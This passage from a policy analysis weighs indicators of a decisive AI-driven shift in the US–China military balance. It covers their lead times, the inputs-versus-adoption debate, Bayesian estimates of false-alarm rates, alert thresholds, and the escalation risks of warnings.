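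A change in a total score or rank should therefore not trigger any alarm on the model warning list. The underlying figures can be more useful, especially when they show a trend that the total would hide. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. A related measure in the 2024 vibrancy tool, the net migration of people with AI skills, made up only about 2 per cent of the total, so even a fall from best to worst on it would have lowered the overall US score by only about two points. An analyst who saw the migration figures would have good reason to ask where those researchers were going instead, and whether Chinese developers were hiring them.

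## Combining the indicators: which lead, which lag and how much they prove

No single indicator can show that a decisive shift is under way, so analysts have to weigh several together. The weight each deserves depends on how early it changes, how well outsiders can observe it, how easily someone could fake it and how closely it relates to war.

### Early signs and specific signs

The lead times below are rough judgments of how long before a shift in the military balance each indicator would start to change. National AI rankings are left out because their totals combine measures with very different lead times.

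| Indicator | Probable lead | Visibility | Ease of faking | Specificity to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New power supply and data centres | 4 to 8 years | High | Hard | Very low |
| Compute in operation | 2 to 6 years | Medium | Hard | Low |
| AI research automation | 1 to 5 years | Low, and very low in China | Medium | Low |
| Silence in a field such as undersea sensing | 2 to 10 years | Medium | Medium | Medium |
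| State ties to AI developers | 1 to 4 years | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Orders for AI-native systems | 1 to 4 years | High in the US, low in China | Labels easy, large repeat orders hard | High |
| Drone and munitions output | 6 months to 2 years | Medium | Totals easy, factories hard | High |
| Reorganization and training | From 3 years before to 1 year after | Medium | New names easy, changed careers hard | High |
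| Exercises against a free opponent | Up to 2 years | Low | Medium | Very high |
| Combat results | None | High but selective | Single videos easy, months of results hard | Highest |

Adding up known delays gives a rough check on the upper rows. Huawei's data centre at Horinger took 20 months from cleared land to its first running building, and two American models each took 13 months to get onto a military network. If training a model takes three months and a brigade trains with it for a year, the total is 48 months. Some steps can overlap, which would shorten the delay, but a model that needs new weapons could take far longer.

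Early indicators are weak evidence of a shift in the military balance because they are consistent with many outcomes. A new data centre, for example, may later be used to improve missile guidance or to sell advertisements, or its owner may go bankrupt. Months of combat results are stronger evidence because few explanations fit them, but by then the losing side has little time to respond.

How much notice a government needs depends on the remedy. A government can repair software in months but may need two years to open a munitions factory. A major American weapon programme takes almost 12 years, longer than the lead time of any indicator in the table. Governments therefore have to start their slowest remedies on weak evidence or accept that those remedies will arrive too late. They can wait for stronger evidence before starting quick remedies.

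### How the order changes by route

| Route to a shift | Likely order of signs | What it can skip | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber breakthrough | Model tests, government access to an unreleased model, urgent repairs, attack | Factories, new units, most doctrine | Days to months |
| Massed drones | Orders for parts, factories, pilot training, new units, combat | Almost nothing | 1 to 3 years |
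| Finding hidden forces | Satellite launches, exercises with decoys, continuous tracking | Mass production of weapons | 1 to 3 years |
| Faster command | Software purchases, unscripted exercises, quicker strikes on moving targets | New factories | 1 to 2 years |
| Undersea detection | Silent researchers, seabed surveys, sensor laying, submarines kept in port | Mass production of weapons | 3 years or more |

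The cryptography announcement of December 2026 came three days after the NSA's urgent advice, which shows that cyber indicators can appear within days of each other. Factories or new doctrine might never follow a cyber breakthrough, so an analyst can't count on them for confirmation.

Except for software updates, massed drones take longer to field than cyber capabilities, because a country has to make the motors, assemble the aircraft and train the crews. A surprising laboratory result should therefore raise the estimated probability of a cyber shift at once, but that of a drone shift very little. It is safest to estimate the two probabilities separately.

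### Inputs first or adoption first

Analysts disagree about which part of the chain decides the outcome. On one view, compute and automated research lead everything else, because AI that improves AI could turn a small advantage into a large one. Chan and colleagues note that with enough compute, many copies of an AI researcher could work in parallel, day and night. If such systems could also design weapons, rewrite military software and plan training, they would speed up the later steps. The country with the best inputs would then also adopt military AI fastest.

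The other view is that adoption and production decide the outcome. Its best-developed version is Jeffrey Ding's work on general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on changes in other technologies. *Engines of Power*, which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, tests the argument on electricity. Factories had electric generators in the 1870s, but productivity in American manufacturing did not rise much until the 1920s. Replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

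Armed forces were also slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and Britain's navy had radio in its fleet by 1900 and a patchy worldwide network by 1914. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

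Ding and Dafoe also argue that a broad civilian industry matters more than an early success. Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. Ten years later, at Tannenberg, its army lacked the equipment and trained people to protect its messages. German commanders read detailed Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness is a less likely explanation for its failure with radio. This is only one comparison, though, and Russian submarines also suffered when the war cut off the supply of German engines.

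If AI followed electricity's timetable, it would not have its full military effect until around the 2050s. That estimate dates from 2021, and AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected. The electricity case also shows that a technology can have a decisive effect well before it has spread everywhere. Ding and Dafoe quote an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important factor in defeating German submarines in 1914–18, two decades before the German air force had its full set of radios. A warning analyst should use the slow timetable to estimate when whole armies will be transformed, but should not rule out an earlier shift because of it.

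Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debated the theory in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews of Ding's 2024 book with his reply. Drezner objects that the theory explains the past but cannot identify the next general-purpose technology in advance, and that a lag of decades is too long for any government to plan around. Ding answers that patents offer an early measure, because researchers can count how many fields have begun to use a technology's vocabulary. Wei and Solingen raise the harder problem that, if AI replaces workers and copies itself, it may not need the large class of trained engineers that spread earlier technologies.

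The two sides can disagree about which country adoption favours. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting on the best models and China as betting on wide use of cheaper ones. Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that Beijing wants dominance through adoption. Ding's book judges the United States better placed to spread AI through its economy, because it is better at training the engineers needed to do so. ChinaTalk quotes a paper in which Ding warns that measures of innovation overrate a rising power that is weak at diffusion. The relevant measure for the military balance is the AI that ordinary military units use, because a policy of promoting adoption is evidence only of intent, and a foreign company's use of a Chinese chatbot adds nothing to the PLA's strength.

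Three observations would go a long way towards settling the dispute:

- The time from a model's release to routine use in ordinary units. If AI can do the work of adoption, this should fall sharply with each generation. A typical delay below three months by the end of 2028 would support the input-first view, and one still above nine months would support the other.
- Results from armies that use the same open-weight model. Large differences on the same task would have to come from training, data and organization.
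- A contest between a side with much better models and a side with more practised units. An unscripted exercise would do, provided that each side could win.

So far, the drone war in Ukraine supports the adoption-first view. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) draws the same lesson from visits to the front and concludes that the side that learns fastest wins. In cyber operations, inputs probably matter more.

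### A bank's leading indicators

*Beyond the Benchmarks* is the most explicit published attempt to apply leading indicators to the whole contest. Five employees of the American bank JPMorganChase wrote it for clients, who mainly want to know how the rivalry will affect their business. The paper covers policy, hardware, models, energy, finance, society, and military and security matters. Its scorecard gives the authors' judgment of who is ahead in each area and which way that area is moving.

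JPMorganChase's most useful idea is to track electricity supply as well as chips. Since 2019, China has added more than eleven times as much annual electricity generation as the United States, and in 2025 it generated more than twice as much in total. Power plants take years to build, so growth in generation could point to a future AI advantage long before model tests show one. However, JPMorganChase also cites estimates that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres may be idle because operators cannot get enough advanced chips. Electricity is a leading indicator only where a shortage of it limits AI, which is not currently the case in China.

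The bank's lists of things to watch are mostly open questions without numbers or dates. The military list consists of data centres in space, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the ease of turning civilian AI to other uses. None of these would show which side would win a war. The question on the hardware list is whether Chinese factories can expand advanced production without the most precise chipmaking machines, which export controls prevent them from buying. An analyst could make this testable by asking whether China will make enough high-bandwidth memory, the part that most limits Huawei, for a million AI chips in any year before 2029.

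JPMorganChase concluded in May 2026 that AI had not yet shifted the military balance in a decisive, observable way, and that its effects were building up gradually. It also warned that models like Anthropic's Mythos could widen gaps in cyber capability overnight. These statements are compatible if they describe different ways AI affects the balance, but a single military score cannot show both.

### From evidence to a probability

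An analyst needs a starting estimate, or prior, before adding any evidence. If each of the five routes independently had a 1 per cent chance of producing a decisive shift within the period, the chance of at least one doing so would be 4.9 per cent. The examples below round this to 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19.

Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable it is if a shift is under way than if it is not. Suppose an analyst observes three things in China:

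1. The PLA places a large repeat order for AI-native drones. Likelihood ratio: 3.
2. Officers who specialize in drones start to command mixed forces. Likelihood ratio: 2.
3. A unit with these drones wins several unscripted exercises under jamming. Likelihood ratio: 4.

If the three indicators are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 2 × 4 = 24. This raises the odds from 1:19 to 24:19, which is a probability of 24/43, or 56 per cent.

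But all three could have one cause. Beijing might have created a single showcase brigade, with generous funding and hand-picked officers, while the rest of the PLA stayed the same. Once the analyst knows about the order, the promotions and victories are less surprising even without a shift. Their likelihood ratios might fall to 1.25 and 1.33, which would lower the combined ratio for all three to 5. The same three events would then give odds of 5 to 19, a probability of 5/24, or 21 per cent.

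The prior matters as much as the overlap.

| Prior | Evidence worth 5 | Evidence worth 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5% | 21% | 56% |
| 10% | 36% | 73% |
| 20% | 56% | 86% |

Nobody can calculate these ratios from past cases, because no AI-driven shift has yet occurred. An analyst should therefore report a range around the 56 per cent estimate. The probability would be 27 per cent if each of the three independent ratios were too high by a factor of 1.5, and 81 per cent if each were too low by the same factor. The arithmetic is still useful because colleagues who disagree can use it to identify whether they differ about the prior, the strength of the evidence or the overlap.

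### Why most alarms would be false

When a shift is unlikely to begin with, even a fairly accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the prior probability of a shift in any period is 5 per cent, and the system sounds an alarm in 80 per cent of periods when a shift is under way and 10 per cent of those when it is not. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 would contain a shift, and the system would catch 40 of them. It would also sound in 95 of the other 950, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be right.

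Frequent checks make false alarms more common. If each monthly check had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without a shift would be 72 per cent.

Requiring a second system to sound as well makes an alarm much more reliable if the two systems' errors are independent. With the same error rates, both would sound in 32 of the 50 periods with a shift and in about 10 of the 950 without one, so a joint alarm would be right 77 per cent of the time. But the pair would miss 18 shifts, where one system alone would miss 10. Whether a missed shift is worse than a false alarm depends on what the government would do in response to an alarm.

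### Matching alerts to responses

A 30 per cent chance of a decisive shift clearly justifies some response, but not emergency mobilization. In the simplest case, a response is worth its cost when the probability of the shift exceeds the cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Repairs that cost $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion in damage are worthwhile at any probability above 2 per cent. A mobilization that costs $40 billion and would prevent $100 billion in damage is worthwhile only above 40 per cent, and the threshold is higher if it might provoke the other side.

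The alert levels below apply this rule. The numbers are illustrative, and a government should set its own before the evidence arrives, while nobody has a stake in the answer.

| Alert | Trigger | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10%, or one threshold crossed | Collect more evidence, test the rival's models, look for innocent explanations | Staff time |
| Preparation | 25%, with evidence from two links of the chain | Repair software, disperse aircraft, order parts that take long to make | Up to a few billion dollars |
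| Warning | 50%, with evidence of performance against a free opponent | Expand production, move forces, bring in allies | Tens of billions of dollars, and perhaps a hostile reaction |

Cyber threats need a lower trigger for preparation, perhaps 10 per cent, because warning may come only days before an attack and repaired software is useful even if no attack comes. They also need an exception to the last row, since an attacker is very unlikely to demonstrate a new cyber weapon in an exercise before using it.

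Analysts should log every forecast with its date, probability and reasons. Decisive shifts are too rare to show whether an analyst forecasts well, so the log should also include smaller questions that can be checked by a set date, such as whether the PLA will place a repeat order by June. If an analyst gives 20 such events a 30 per cent chance each, about six should happen. If twelve do, the analyst's estimates were too low, and the analyst may also be underestimating the chance of a decisive shift.

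Reviews should happen on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, with an extra one after a major model release. Otherwise people will tend to revise thresholds just when the evidence is about to cross them. A changed threshold should apply only to later evidence, and the old one should stay in the log.

Some indicators will stop working because people start trying to score well on them. For example, if promotions come to depend on the Pentagon's measure of how fast its projects deploy AI, offices may install software that soldiers never open. An analyst should then replace the indicator with one that is harder to influence, such as how often units choose the software on real deployments.

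A rival can also exploit a published threshold. If it knows that a repeat order ten times the size of the trial will set off an alarm, it can place several smaller orders. Keeping the thresholds secret prevents this but makes it easier for the analysts to change them unnoticed. The analysts could publish a hash of the full list of thresholds, so that others could check later that it had not changed.

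### When a warning makes war more likely

A false alarm can help cause the danger it describes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A government that thinks its opponent will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces might attack first, even if the opponent could never gain that ability.

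James Fearon, another contributor, gives good reasons to doubt that AGI would make such a disarming strike reliable. The attacker could not test the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. An alarm about a disarming strike should therefore start from a lower prior than one about drones. If that prior is 1 per cent, the alarm that was right 30 per cent of the time would be right only 7 per cent of the time.

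Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other has, and suggests that faster, more open development could be safer. Brundage in effect replies that speed is also dangerous, because competitors skip safety and security work. Governments cannot easily follow both arguments when deciding how fast to build AI, but they can follow both when handling warnings, by telling a rival what worries them before they respond and by not treating every warning as a reason to accelerate.

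One side's alarm can also trigger the other's. If American analysts report that China is pulling ahead, Washington may buy more compute and drones. Chinese analysts would see those purchases in their own indicators and advise Beijing to do the same. The next American review would then find a Chinese buildup that the first alarm had helped to cause. Analysts should record which of a rival's moves followed an alert at home and give those moves less weight as evidence of an independent plan.

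Defensive responses carry the least risk. Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on AGI projects into protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. Repairing networks and dispersing aircraft protect a country without making a surprise attack on its rival much easier. Threats work poorly against sabotage or cyber attacks that nobody can trace. Hiding AI facilities may protect them, but it leaves the rival's analysts with less evidence and more reason to assume the worst.

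In another contribution to the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to tell military AI from civilian AI, such as distinct hardware or verifiable marks. This would make early indicators much more specific to military AI, since outsiders could see which chips an army was using. It would also require rivals to give up some of the secrecy they value most.

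Repeated false alarms create the opposite risk, that nobody acts on a true one. Lyons and colleagues, who work for a think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt, imagine a war over Taiwan in 2027. China's exercises grow larger for months, and US forces go on alert each time, until ships and aircraft need repairs and officials start ignoring the warnings. The scenario is fictional and the group wants faster military reform, but the mechanism is plausible. A rival could also set off alarms on purpose. If 70 per cent of alarms are false, there is about a one in three chance that the first three will all be false. Officials should know this before the first alarm. An alert should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless new evidence justifies renewing it, and the forces involved should be able to sustain their response for that long.
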